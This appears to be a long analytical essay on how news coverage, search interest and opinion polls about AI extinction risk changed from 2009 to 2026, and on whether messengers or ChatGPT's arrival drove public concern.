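*The New York Times* began to write much more about AI in 2009, and a growing share of those articles mentioned the loss of human control. Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, studied more than three million articles that the newspaper published between January 1986 and the spring of 2016. They extracted over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot" and paid three online workers per paragraph to rate how optimistic it was about AI and mark which of 15 hopes and fears it expressed.

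Articles that mentioned AI were rarest in 1995 and multiplied from late 2009. Fast and Horvitz could not explain the increase, but they noted that neural networks were coming back into use and that the newspaper had run a front-page story about the Asilomar meeting, which Horvitz had convened. One 2009 article reported that computer scientists were debating limits on research that might lead to a loss of human control. Russell began to raise the problem publicly four years later.

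Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years. The share of AI articles that expressed fear of losing control still more than tripled from its 1980s level, but the workers found only 231 mentions of this fear in thirty years, or about one every seven weeks. Even that count may be too high, because Fast and Horvitz included a mention if just one of the three workers saw it. When they checked this rule on another fear, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs did not express it. They also found that loss of control took up a growing share of Reddit comments about AI between 2010 and 2015, so the worry wasn't confined to journalists.

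For the blog post *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, Nerlich (2023) searched a database of English-language news for articles that combined AI with the phrase "existential risk". She found just over 2,000 from 2005 to 8 June 2023, with an upturn from about 2017. The phrase is academic, and her search would have missed any article that quoted Hawking on the end of the human race without using it. Still, 2,000 articles in 18 years is very few for the whole English-language press.

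About 200 of these articles came from British newspapers, and Nerlich looked at whom they quoted. Nick Bostrom appeared from the first year, 2007. The astronomer Martin Rees appeared from 2012 as a founder of Cambridge's centre for existential risk, which some tabloids called the centre for Terminator studies. From 2015, Musk appeared alongside them increasingly often. Her account mentions Russell only as one of Hawking's co-authors. British readers who encountered the idea before 2023 therefore often did so through academics, though seldom through one who built AI.

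### Whom journalists quoted

In news coverage of AI more broadly, academics had to compete with companies for attention. *An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 factsheet by Brennen, Nielsen and a third colleague, analysed eight months of reporting on AI in six mainstream British news outlets. According to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, nearly 60% of the articles concerned industry's new products (including running shoes and sex robots), announcements and other initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, mostly chief executives or other senior managers. Universities supplied little more than half as many sources as industry, and government a sixth as many. Musk's name came up in 12% of the articles.

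Studies of other countries' newspapers had similar findings. According to a count published by Tech Policy Press, 67% of the people *The New York Times* quoted in its AI reporting worked in commercial technology. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, describes comparable results from Canada and a review of 30 studies, most of which found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". The research suggests that most coverage was closer to business news, though Nielsen grants that some articles fit technologists' complaint to him that journalists were obsessed with killer robots.

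When journalists did write about AI risks, they often focused on risks other than machines escaping human control. Bruinsma and colleagues cite a study of mostly American articles centred on AI, 47% of which explicitly discussed risks. The study's risk categories were cyber-attacks, disinformation, surveillance and biased data, with none for loss of control.

A professor's warning could therefore appear in a newspaper and be followed by a month of product news. The figures also slightly support the messenger explanation, because they show that, years before 2023, executives already had better access to journalists than academics did. In 2018 executives mostly used that access to talk about their products. When the heads of three leading AI companies signed the extinction statement, reporters were already used to quoting executives.

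### Six months either side of ChatGPT

Igor Ryazanov, Carl Öhman and Johanna Björklund made the most detailed comparison of coverage before and after ChatGPT's release, in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*. They wanted to know what most people read, so they started from a list of the most visited English-language news sites. They left out sites that require a subscription, such as *The New York Times*, because collecting articles from them is technically difficult and raises legal and ethical problems. Of the 18 remaining sites, eight were American, five British and five Indian. The researchers searched each site for "AI", "ChatGPT" and "machine learning", and collected 15,539 articles published between 31 May 2022 and 31 May 2023. Removing duplicates, articles in other languages and articles that didn't mention AI in the text left 5,846.

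The monthly average rose more than sixfold, from 132 articles before the release to 842 afterwards. The tenfold rise given in the paper's abstract doesn't match the averages in the body. Even sixfold may be slightly too high, because the researchers found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages. Growth also varied by outlet. BuzzFeed published about three times as much on AI as before, whereas only about 1% of the Fox News articles dated from the first six months. Many people who never looked for technology news probably saw AI in their usual news for the first time.

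To measure talk of danger, Ryazanov and his colleagues used software that labels the kinds of situation a sentence describes. For example, a sentence about artists warning against AI-generated images gets the label "Warning". The software labelled 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI, and the researchers selected 19 labels connected with danger, such as risk, attack, weapons and theft. The share of articles with at least one of these labels rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

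Part of this rise may simply reflect longer discussions of AI. Articles published after the release mentioned AI more often, and the software attached about a fifth more labels to each one, so each had more chances to receive a danger label. But danger labels also rose from 1.76% to 2.19% of all labels, and the share of "Warning" labels tripled, so the tone did change somewhat.

The software could not reliably distinguish sentences in which AI was the danger from those in which it protected against danger. Two of the researchers therefore read 400 of the danger sentences, 200 from each period. One judged that AI was the source of danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other's figures were 31% and 67.5%. In the earlier sentences, AI had often been a remedy or neutral.

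For general news readers, the increase in the number of AI articles mattered far more than the change in their tone. The averages imply that the 18 sites published about 50 articles a month with danger language before ChatGPT and about 377 afterwards, roughly 7.5 times as many. Growth in AI coverage accounts for a factor of 6.4, and the change in tone for a further factor of about 1.2.

Many of the new sentences about danger concerned particular abuses, such as email fraud and cheating in school exams, rather than extinction. Vague threats, which might include extinction, also became about twice as common among the danger sentences, rising from 13% to 28% by one reader's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's. But the share of articles that mentioned artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people, stayed at about 1.9%. There were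 100 such articles in six months, up from 15. This suggests that interest in the more distant prospects for AI grew at the same rate as interest in AI generally, though the measure is rough because a report on the extinction statement needn't use the term.

### What rose before the pause letter

The second six months include the pause letter and, on their last two days, the extinction statement. An average for the whole period can't show whether ChatGPT or these two documents brought the extra coverage. The monthly count is more helpful because it starts rising around the end of November 2022, nearly four months before the pause letter. It follows the same pattern as Google searches.

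*Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (2023) also found that headlines about ChatGPT and AI increased sharply from December 2022 to March 2023. It links the growth to a series of new products. Microsoft added OpenAI's technology to its Bing search engine in early February, OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, and Google opened its chatbot Bard to a limited number of users on 21 March. The pause letter is dated 22 March, so it can't have caused most of that rise.

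The change in tone is harder to date because Ryazanov and colleagues compared only the two halves of the year. Reports of the pause letter and of Hinton's warnings in May probably account for some of the extra sentences labelled "Warning". Roe and Perkins, in *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, read 671 British headlines from January to May 2023 and found that they alternated between claims of great promise and warnings of danger. Their study also covers the months before and after the pause letter, so it has the same limitation.

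The Swedish opinion pieces have exact dates. Bruinsma and colleagues began with 318 articles that mentioned AI and kept the 74 that were mainly about it. An economist, a computer scientist and a political scientist divided the articles among themselves and sorted them by the kind of risk central to each argument. Thirty-two articles had no central risk, 31 focused on present or near-term risks, such as biased facial recognition, and 11 focused on hypothetical or existential ones. The number of articles rose from January 2023, and those about short-term risks increased most.

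On 24 February 2023, six days after printing the article about Russian roulette, the newspaper *Göteborgs-Posten* ran a piece whose title means roughly "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems". (One of the study's researchers had co-written it, so a colleague classified it.) So Swedes were arguing in print about whether talk of catastrophe was a distraction a month before the pause letter made the debate international.

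Academics wrote 31 of the Swedish pieces, people in companies wrote 15, and politicians wrote 14. This is nearly the reverse of the British pattern, perhaps because opinion editors look for professors while news desks report product launches. Academics who worried about extinction had ample access to these pages, but no politician or representative of a non-governmental organisation wrote about the subject.

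### Searches for AI and searches for extinction

*Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (2023) shows that Google searches for AI rose in the United States and worldwide after ChatGPT's release. Tweets about AI in a random sample also increased. But more interest in AI did not necessarily mean more interest in its dangers. None of the five words that most distinguished tweets after the release from earlier ones concerned risk. Besides the names of AI tools, they included "openai", "memecoins" and "binance", a cryptocurrency exchange.

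*Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026) combines American searches for 20 AI-related terms, and a single pattern of general interest accounts for 58.8% of the variation. A second, weaker pattern separates the later surge in searches about generative AI and its governance from earlier ones. So after ChatGPT, Americans searched more and also searched for different things. The paper's index of general interest agrees moderately well with a poll that asked Americans how much they had heard about AI, but the comparison uses only three dates, which is too few to show much.

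Worldwide Google searches for "AI extinction" followed a different course. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) charted them from August 2021 to September 2025. They grew unevenly from a very low base and peaked in late May 2023, when the extinction statement came out. The British summit that November had little effect on them. "AI suicide" attracted far more searches, with peaks after news coverage of the deaths of a Belgian man and two American teenagers. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the last of those deaths was in the news.

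Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when several hundred experts and executives used the word "extinction", which supports the messenger explanation. ChatGPT led people to look up AI, but few of them looked up extinction. Even the peak was small and brief, so the messengers did not create much lasting curiosity about the subject either.

Google Trends, the tool behind these charts, has several weaknesses as a measure of public attention. It shows a term's popularity relative to the highest point on the chart, not the number of searches, so one very popular term makes the others look flat. People who had just heard of the danger might have typed Hinton's name, or "will AI kill us", instead of "AI extinction". The statement was also only one sentence, so anyone who had seen it in a headline had little left to look up. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that search data are volatile and only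 illustrative. They also argue, based on a test of different messages, that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction, and the chart suits that argument.

### AlphaGo, GPT-3 and LaMDA

If AI risk drew attention in 2023 because people could see what AI could do, earlier visible advances should have drawn some attention too. At least four are worth comparing with ChatGPT.

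| Advance | Who could use it at first | Public reaction |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, March 2016 | Nobody outside DeepMind, though anyone could watch | Heavy coverage, and a national shock in South Korea |
| GPT-3, June 2020 | Mainly software developers | Modest interest online |
| LaMDA, June 2022 | Google employees | A brief media stir about whether it was conscious |
| Image generators, 2022 | Anyone with an internet connection | Wide interest, mostly cheerful |
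| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Anyone with an internet connection | A lasting rise in news coverage and searches |

The Go program AlphaGo shows that a dramatic advance could bring AI to public attention without a chatbot. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), its match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, led journalists to interview AI researchers about everything from self-driving cars to the future of the human race. South Korea, Lee's home country, reacted most strongly. *“Alphago Shock” and AI’s Effect on Korean Society* (Maeng, 2018) describes "huge and unprecedented interest in AI technology". The South China Morning Post's *Now it’s personal* quotes a Korean headline about the "horrifying evolution" of AI and a Go correspondent who said many people had spent the evening drinking.

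Koreans seem to have drawn an economic lesson from the AlphaGo match. The South China Morning Post reported a call for the country to compete in an AI race, where analysts thought it was well behind China and the United States. Maeng studied the phrase "AlphaGo shock" alongside "the Fourth Industrial Revolution", which also became fashionable at the time. Neither source measures how often Koreans discussed losing control of AI, so some may have worried about it. Still, a visible advance in AI can evidently make a country want more of it, and the people who interpret the advance may influence how the public reacts.

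AlphaGo also played only Go, so a viewer could be amazed by it and have no reason to think it would affect her job or her children. McCombs found that news coverage in general makes an issue a public priority only if people see its relevance.

GPT-3 was a much more general system, and its case helps separate what a machine can do from how easily people can try it. In *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception*, Murayama, Miyazaki and colleagues (2024) collected tweets about AI tools from June 2020 to 2 May 2023. They found about 498,000 that mentioned GPT-3 in almost three years, and 5.98 million that mentioned ChatGPT in five months. ChatGPT therefore drew about 80 times as many tweets per month, and the true gap is probably wider, because the GPT-3 total includes tweets from after ChatGPT's release. Only 39,000 tweets mentioned GPT-3.5, the improved model that ChatGPT ran on, by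 name.

ChatGPT followed instructions better than GPT-3, but not 80 times better. Murayama and colleagues stress that its user-friendly interface attracted the general public as well as academics and professionals. It had a million users within five days. This supports a version of the timing explanation in which much of the capability existed in 2020 and the public responded when it became easy to use.

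The LaMDA affair is the closest thing to a test of a warning from an insider. In June 2022 *The Washington Post* reported that Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, had talked at length with LaMDA, one of the company's language models, and concluded that it was sentient. Google put him on leave after he published a transcript. *The Curious Case of LaMDA, the AI that Claimed to Be Sentient* (Story, 2022) recounts that Lemoine also said LaMDA wanted researchers to ask its consent before experimenting on it and wanted to learn transcendental meditation. The claims fascinated the press, but experts did not believe them.

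Readers could study the transcript but couldn't question LaMDA, so they had to take either Lemoine's word or his critics', and the choice was easy. Kahn (2022), in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher’s claim that his chatbot became ‘sentient’ is ridiculous*, wrote that if AI researchers could agree on one thing, it was that Lemoine was wrong. His claim was about consciousness, not danger to people, so it is an imperfect comparison with the warnings of 2023. The affair falls within the first six months that Ryazanov and colleagues studied, so their average of 132 articles a month already includes any extra coverage it brought.

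Public access to generative AI may not have been enough to raise concern about it. Anyone could use Midjourney or Stable Diffusion to make pictures from text months before ChatGPT, and people tweeted about Midjourney 1.3 million times. But in most of the 14 languages that Murayama and colleagues examined, tweets about image tools were more positive than tweets about chatbots. The researchers suggest that image tools drew enthusiasts who used them for fun, while chatbots also reached people who feared for their jobs. Some newspaper coverage in 2022 was also lighthearted. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, more than a fifth of the sentences from before ChatGPT that were selected for describing AI in human terms came from stories about what AI "thinks" a celebrity will look like in old age.

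ChatGPT therefore had several advantages. Anyone could use it, as they could the image generators, but it also held a conversation and did written work that many people are paid or marked for. Its rivals and successors arrived within weeks of one another, so journalists kept having new reasons to return to the subject, whereas AlphaGo's match was over in a week. Five cases are too few to show which of these advantages mattered most.

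Experts also responded differently to the advances. Newspaper readers alarmed by LaMDA in June 2022 would have found AI researchers united in telling them not to worry. Readers alarmed by GPT-4 the following spring could learn from the same newspapers that Hinton and Bengio were worried too.

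## Opinion polls from 2015 to 2026

In April 2015, about three months after that year's letter appeared, Monmouth University polled 1,005 American adults by telephone, and 44% said they were worried that machines with artificial intelligence could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. This suggests that the public did not simply ignore the danger until ChatGPT came out, although people often tell pollsters they are worried about something they have barely thought about.

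### Monmouth's question in 2015 and 2023

Most Americans who worried about AI in 2015 had not been following it. Only 12% of Monmouth's sample had heard a lot about recent developments, 35% had heard nothing, and 30% did not know the term. Those who had heard nothing were about as worried as those who had heard a lot (47% and 44%). The interviewers had just told respondents that AI meant computers "able to think for themselves" and had asked about armed drones that decide which buildings to attack. Many people probably formed their opinion during the call, perhaps influenced by films.

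The people most likely to have come across a warning from Hawking or Russell were the least worried. Among college graduates, 21% had heard a lot about AI and 28% were worried about the threat to humanity. Among people with no education beyond high school, 8% had heard a lot and 54% were worried. This suggests that the academics' warnings were not the main source of the public's worry. It doesn't show that reading the news reassured graduates, because they differ from other people in many ways.

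Monmouth University asked the same question again in January 2023, and 55% were worried, a rise of 11 points. The share who were very worried rose from 16% to 25%, and the share who were not at all worried fell from 27% to 16%. The margin of error was 3.1 points for the first poll and 5.7 points for the second, which sampled 805 people. The margin for the difference between them is √(3.1² + 5.7²), or about 6.5 points, so the 11-point rise is unlikely to be chance.

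Neither the pause letter nor Hinton's public warning can explain this rise, because Monmouth's interviewers called people between 26 and 30 January, seven weeks before the date on the letter and about three months before the warning. ChatGPT was two months old by then, and 60% of the sample had heard of it or of similar products. Those dates fit the timing explanation, but two polls eight years apart can't isolate the effect of ChatGPT. AlphaGo, Russell's book and years of remarks by Musk also came between the two polls, and worry might have reached 55% well before November 2022.

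Hearing more about AI seems to explain little of the rise in worry. In 2015, 44% of those who had heard a lot about AI were worried, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little and 47% of those who had heard nothing. By 2023, the share who had heard a lot had risen from 12% to 35%, while 52% had heard a little and 13% had heard nothing. Had each group stayed as worried as in 2015, the total would have been 0.35 × 44 + 0.52 × 42 + 0.13 × 47, or about 43%. Instead, worry grew among both close and casual followers of AI news, and Monmouth again found similar levels in the two groups. Differences in education may hide some effect of the news, because those who followed it most closely in 2015 were also the best educated, and educated people worried less.

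Monmouth's other general questions got almost the same answers in 2023 as in 2015. The share who thought AI would do society more harm than good went from 42% to 41%, and the share who expected thinking machines to hurt jobs and the economy went from 72% to 73%. Growing pessimism about AI in general therefore can't explain the extra worry about extinction. Pessimism about AI is also much older than the warnings. In 1987, another pollster found that 39% of Americans expected more harm than good.

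Between Monmouth's two surveys, other pollsters asked about the danger in different words. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022) lists a 2017 poll by Morning Consult in which 50% of Americans agreed that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat and 31% disagreed. Some people agree with almost any statement a pollster puts to them, so the 50% figure probably overstates the worry. When Brookings asked in 2018, 32% called AI a threat to humans, 24% said it was no threat, and the rest presumably took neither side.

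In 2018, GovAI, a research group that studies how to govern AI, asked Americans about machines able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than a typical person. The median respondent saw a 54% chance of such machines by 2028. In a 2016 survey by Grace and her colleagues, AI researchers had given even odds for 2061, though for a somewhat stricter standard. So the public doesn't seem to have shared the researchers' belief that capable AI was far away. This is a problem for any version of the timing explanation in which ChatGPT mainly persuaded people that such machines were coming. However, people with no idea of the answer often choose a figure near 50%. Few of GovAI's respondents saw making AI's aims match human values as a priority, although 12% expected the results of such machines to be extremely bad, possibly including extinction.

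### Naming AI without a prompt

The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaigning non-profit, measures awareness of extinction risk from AI by asking Americans to list the three events they think most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. It counts anyone who mentions AI, "robots" or "computers" as aware, but does not count the answer "technology". Its *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives the results of five surveys, each of about 300 people.

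| Survey | Share who named AI | Change since the previous survey | Margin of error on the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | | |
| April 2023 | 12% | +5 points | ±4.7 |
| April 2024 | 15% | +3 points | ±5.5 |
| December 2025 | 24% | +9 points | ±6.3 |
| Summer 2026 | 34% | +10 points | ±7.2 |

The margins in the last column are based on the usual formula for a 95% margin, 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share in a random sample of *n* people. This gives 2.9 points for 7% of 300 people and 3.7 points for 12%. The margin on the change between them is √(2.9² + 3.7²), or 4.7 points, so the rise from 7% to 12% is borderline. It amounts to about 21 people in one sample and 36 in the next, and it would have fallen within the margin if two of those 36 had written something else. The rise from 12% to 15% could easily be noise, but the rises to 24% and 34% are too large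 for that.

The Observatory also thinks awareness is now growing faster, though it calls this more speculative. If awareness had grown at a constant rate from April 2024 to the summer of 2026, it would have been about 29% in December 2025. The survey that month found 24%, which is too close to 29% to rule out steady growth.

The timing of these changes fits poorly with the messenger explanation. Between April 2023 and April 2024, Hinton and Bengio warned the public, company leaders signed the extinction statement and Sunak held his summit, yet awareness rose by only three points. It rose by 19 points over roughly the next two years, after the best-known messengers had spoken and while AI was becoming much more capable. The Observatory guesses that faster progress and the heavily reported AI incidents of summer 2026 raised awareness. But the samples are small enough that the true rise in the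 first year could have been as large as eight points, and warnings may need time and repetition to have an effect. New warnings also appeared later, including Yudkowsky and Soares's book in 2025.

The series is less reliable than the margins suggest, because the formula assumes a random sample. The Observatory recruits through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and accepts only American adults who are fluent in English. People who earn money online probably hear more about AI than other people do. Otto, who reported the survey of December 2025, admits that some participants don't take every question seriously and that some answers contradict each other. Otto did not find the 24% very meaningful by itself, but trusted the upward trend. That is reasonable if the panel's faults stay the same from year to year, but they may not, since a participant in 2026 could have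 asked a chatbot for three causes of extinction and pasted in the reply.

The series also has no true baseline, because people were already using ChatGPT when it began, but British polls provide one. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* describes a question that asks people to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. The share of Britons who chose robots or AI was 5% in 2016, 7% in February 2022, and 17% by about the time of the extinction statement in 2023. No other danger on the list had gained since 2022.

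The share rose by only two points in the first six years, although they included AlphaGo's victory, *Human Compatible* and, a few months before the 2022 poll, Russell's four lectures on the BBC. It then rose by ten points in 15 months. The British figures can't show how much of that rise came from ChatGPT and how much from the letters and Hinton. The warnings may still have had some effect before then. According to YouGov, only 27% of Britons thought in 2016 that their government should prepare for threats from AI, and by 2022 opinion had changed more on this than on any other danger. People may have thought the government should have a plan without believing that AI was among the most likely causes of human extinction. When YouGov (2022) asked Britons whether an extinction was more likely to come from technology or from an environmental cause, 27% chose technology and 51% the environment.

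### How much concern the polls of 2023 measured

In April 2023, after the pause letter, 46% of Americans told YouGov that they were very or somewhat concerned about AI causing the end of the human race. Critics complained that the pollsters had first asked about a pause in AI development and had mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". YouGov ran a second poll a few days later that asked about extinction before asking about a pause, let people answer that AI could not possibly end humanity, and listed AI among nine possible causes. Again, 46% said they were very or somewhat concerned about AI.

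The second poll also suggested that such answers may mean little. AI ranked fifth of the nine possible causes, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%). A quarter of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion ending the human race. When the pollsters asked about extinction from any cause, before naming specific ones, only 43% were concerned. It is inconsistent to worry more about AI ending humanity than about humanity ending from any cause, so naming a cause must itself produce some of the concern.

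In the YouGov poll, 63% of people who often used AI tools were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of those who never used them. The timing explanation predicts this, since regular users see the most of what AI can do. But young people use AI more, and 60% of adults under 30 were concerned compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over, so the difference may be due to age. Ten weeks earlier, Monmouth had found the opposite age pattern, with 61% of people aged 55 and over worried, compared with 46% of those under 35. Monmouth reached people by telephone and YouGov through an online panel, which may be part of the reason. Given these opposite results, neither pollster's age figures can be very precise.

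In a Reuters/Ipsos poll published in mid-May 2023, 61% of 4,415 Americans agreed that AI could have uncontrollable effects so harmful that they would risk humankind's future. This is higher than Monmouth's or YouGov's figure, and AI Impacts' list helps to explain why. Reuters and Ipsos asked whether people agreed that something could happen, while polls that asked for a probability got much less alarming answers. When Public First asked that March for the chance of AI causing extinction within a hundred years, the median choice among six options was 1%. In a poll by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, the median was about 15% by 2100, although the most common answer was around 1% (Rethink Priorities, 2024).

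Rethink Priorities (2023) noted that people who say they are "concerned" about an outcome may mean that they think it is likely, that they think it would be terrible, or that they actually worry about it. So in April 2023 its pollsters asked 2,444 Americans how much they worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects. About seven in ten worried only a little or not at all, and fewer than one in ten worried a lot. The pollsters also asked for the most likely cause of human extinction, and 4% chose AI, compared with 42% for nuclear war.

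Rethink Priorities repeated the question about daily worry in early June. In the six weeks or so between the two polls, Hinton had left Google to speak about the danger and the Center for AI Safety had published the extinction statement. According to AI Impacts, the share who worried at least a fair amount rose from 29% to 32%, a change that chance might explain in samples of this size. The warnings therefore did little to increase daily worry, at least within a few days of the statement. Yet 59% of the June sample agreed with the extinction statement when they read it, and many people might have agreed with it in April too.

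### Concern from 2025 to 2026

Concern did not grow steadily after 2023. When YouGov (2025) asked again about the end of the human race, 37% were concerned in March 2025 and 43% in June, both below the 46% of April 2023. ChatGPT and its rivals had improved a great deal in those two years, and Hinton and Bengio were still warning about AI, but neither the improvements nor the warnings had produced a lasting rise in concern.

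The figures were much higher in 2026. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. Quinnipiac's question, like Monmouth's, asked whether AI could threaten humanity rather than whether it will end it. Loosely compared, the share who were very worried or very concerned rose from 16% in 2015 to 25% in early 2023 and 38% in 2026. Earlier in September, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a poll in which about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. All three polls followed that summer's AI incidents, so they may have measured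 concern at a peak.

Much of the recent growth in concern has been among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Both groups could use the same chatbots and read about the same incidents, so visible capability can't be the whole explanation. People may also take their view of AI from politicians and commentators they already trust, which would be a kind of messenger effect in which the messengers need not be scientists.

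### Extinction, jobs and other worries

Americans have long worried more about AI's effect on work than about its threat to humanity. In a 2015 Monmouth poll, 72% expected AI to harm jobs and the economy, while 44% worried that it could threaten humanity. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in March that 70% expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025. In the same poll, 80% said they were concerned about AI, but they might have been thinking of jobs, schools or the effect of data centres on electricity bills. An NBC News poll that month, reported by The Washington Times (2026), found that 26% of voters viewed AI favourably and 46% unfavourably. Only Iran was less popular among the subjects in the poll. With those figures, a politician could gain support by attacking AI without mentioning extinction.

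When pollsters list specific harms, extinction tends to rank low. Early in 2026, 84% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy, roughly twice as many as were concerned about a technology ending the human race. Even in Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own. Russell's warning is about AI acting on its own. Some of the 73% who feared for human survival must therefore have been thinking mainly of a dictator or terrorist using AI.

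AI also competes with other dangers for public attention. YouGov (2025) asked Americans in August 2025 to choose up to three likely causes of extinction. Some 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change, 26% a pandemic, 22% an asteroid and 16% AI. The AI figure, recorded nearly three years after ChatGPT's release, was close to the 17% of Britons who had chosen AI in 2023. Four months after the American poll, 24% of the Observatory's participants named AI without a list to choose from. A list should remind people of AI, so the Observatory's higher figure probably reflects how unusual its participants are, though a list also reminds people of other dangers they might choose instead.

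### Which measure was missing before 2023

AI also ranked low among ordinary political issues, with only 6% of voters putting it in their top two in 2026. Jain argued that the danger stays theoretical for voters who see no effect on their own lives, and pointed out that voters opposed bans on automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which AI already affects most. In the spring, YouGov (2026) found that 61% of Americans thought AI would affect society a lot, but only 19% expected it to affect their own lives a lot. Similarly, 70% of respondents in Quinnipiac's March poll expected fewer jobs for people in general, while 30% of employed respondents were concerned about losing their own jobs to AI. These findings fit McCombs's point about relevance.

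Few pollsters seem to have asked before 2023 how highly Americans ranked AI among other issues. So few ranked it highly even in 2026 that it was almost certainly a low priority from 2015 to 2022 as well. Neither ChatGPT nor Hinton's warnings made it a high priority, so politicians who took up extinction risk in 2023 were not responding to voters who cared about it above other issues.

Awareness was also low. Only 7% of the Observatory's first sample named AI unprompted, even though the survey came after ChatGPT's release, and only 7% of Britons had picked it from a list earlier that year. Awareness has since changed more than any other measure. Even with generous allowance for the faults of an online panel, far more people now think of AI when they think of human extinction.

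In 2015, nearly half of Americans already expressed concern about AI when pollsters asked. The public did not find the early academics' conclusion absurd. Many people were ready to agree with it but had never heard the argument, and those who did agree had little reason to think about it again after the poll.

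## Experiments on whether the messenger matters

Researchers could test whether the messenger matters by giving several thousand people the same warning about AI and randomly varying who it is said to come from. Each person would see it attributed to Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell or the head of an AI company, or with no name at all. Any large difference in how worried the groups were afterwards would be due to the messenger. Hovland and Weiss ran this kind of test in 1951, on subjects such as atomic submarines, but nobody appears to have published one on catastrophic AI risk.

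In 2023 a reader of a Rethink Priorities report suggested that warnings about AI risk might suffer from coming largely from "nerdy white men". David Moss, who wrote the report, replied that an experiment on messengers would be "relatively straightforward". He doubted this theory, because women in his organisation's surveys were more inclined than men to expect harm from AI and to support a pause. Researchers have usually varied the text rather than the messenger. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes an experiment that gave people randomly chosen packets of reading, without comparing speakers. Some packets described AI in human terms, others avoided such terms, and one, called "Doomsday", contained articles about severe risks to society.

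Even an ideal experiment could only compare speakers today. The messenger explanation is partly a claim about 2015, and researchers can no longer recruit a public that has never seen a capable chatbot.

### The Existential Risk Observatory's tests

In December 2022 the Existential Risk Observatory showed people real warnings and measured the effect. Its researcher Alexia Georgiadis recruited 500 Americans and Dutch people through Prolific and split them into ten groups of 50. Each group read one article or watched one video. The Observatory's *Paper Summary* lists some of the items, including a CNN clip titled "Hawking: A.I. could be end of human race", a video of Musk called "I Tried To Warn You", a Vox article that explains the danger in 500 words, and two articles from the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*.

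Before and after, participants answered the Observatory's usual question about the three likeliest causes of human extinction, and estimated the chance that AI would cause it. Georgiadis counted people as more aware if they named AI for the first time or moved it up their list. The share who did so ranged from 26% to 64% depending on the item, and averaged 40%. The average estimate of the chance of extinction from AI rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

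Georgiadis used a pre-post design, asking the same people the same questions before and after a message. There was no comparison group, so the procedure itself may have caused some of the change. People who have just read that AI might wipe out humanity and are then asked the same question again can easily guess what the researchers hope to hear. A group that read about something else would have shown how many people change their answers anyway.

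The Hawking clip did especially well, which may support the messenger explanation, but the experiment didn't separate Hawking's effect from that of the rest of the clip. One reader of the results credited Hawking's reputation as a genius and thought it helped that he was less politically divisive than Musk. Another doubted that reputation could explain the result and pointed to the writer James Barrat, who also appears in the clip and speaks very smoothly. The format may have helped too, since videos raised the estimated chance of extinction by 4.8 points more than articles did. The clip combined Hawking, Barrat, CNN and the video format, and only one group of 50 saw it. To isolate Hawking's contribution, Georgiadis would have needed a second group that heard the same words in the same format from somebody else.

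The groups of 50 were also small enough for chance to affect the results noticeably. If all ten items had been equally effective, at 40%, the groups' results would still have varied with a standard deviation of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 50), or about 7 points, and the best and worst would typically have been about 21 points apart. The actual gap was 38 points, so some items probably did work better than others, but chance alone would be expected to produce a gap roughly half that size.

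The Existential Risk Observatory ran a second test in April 2023 with 350 Americans, again in groups of 50. This time the researchers also asked how concerned people were and whether they trusted the outlet.

| Item | Share who newly named AI or ranked it higher | Rise in average estimate of extinction risk | Rise in concern (scale of 0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Economist* | 52% | About 8 points | 1.5 |
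| CNBC | 48% | 9 points | 1.3 |
| CNN | 48% | 9 points | 1.5 |
| *Time*, by Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 points | 1.3 |
| *Time*, by Barten and Yampolskiy | Between 30% and 48% | About 4 points | 1.3 |
| Fox News video | About 30% | About 8 points | 0.7 |
| Fox News article | About 30% | About 4 points | 0.9 |

More than 80% of participants trusted *The Economist*, CNBC, CNN and *Time*, compared with 62% for the Fox video and 55% for the Fox article. The first four items in the table raised awareness in 49% of the 200 people who saw them, and the two Fox items did so in about 30% of the 100 who saw those. The margin of error on that difference is about 11 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If the outlet counts as a messenger, this supports the messenger explanation.

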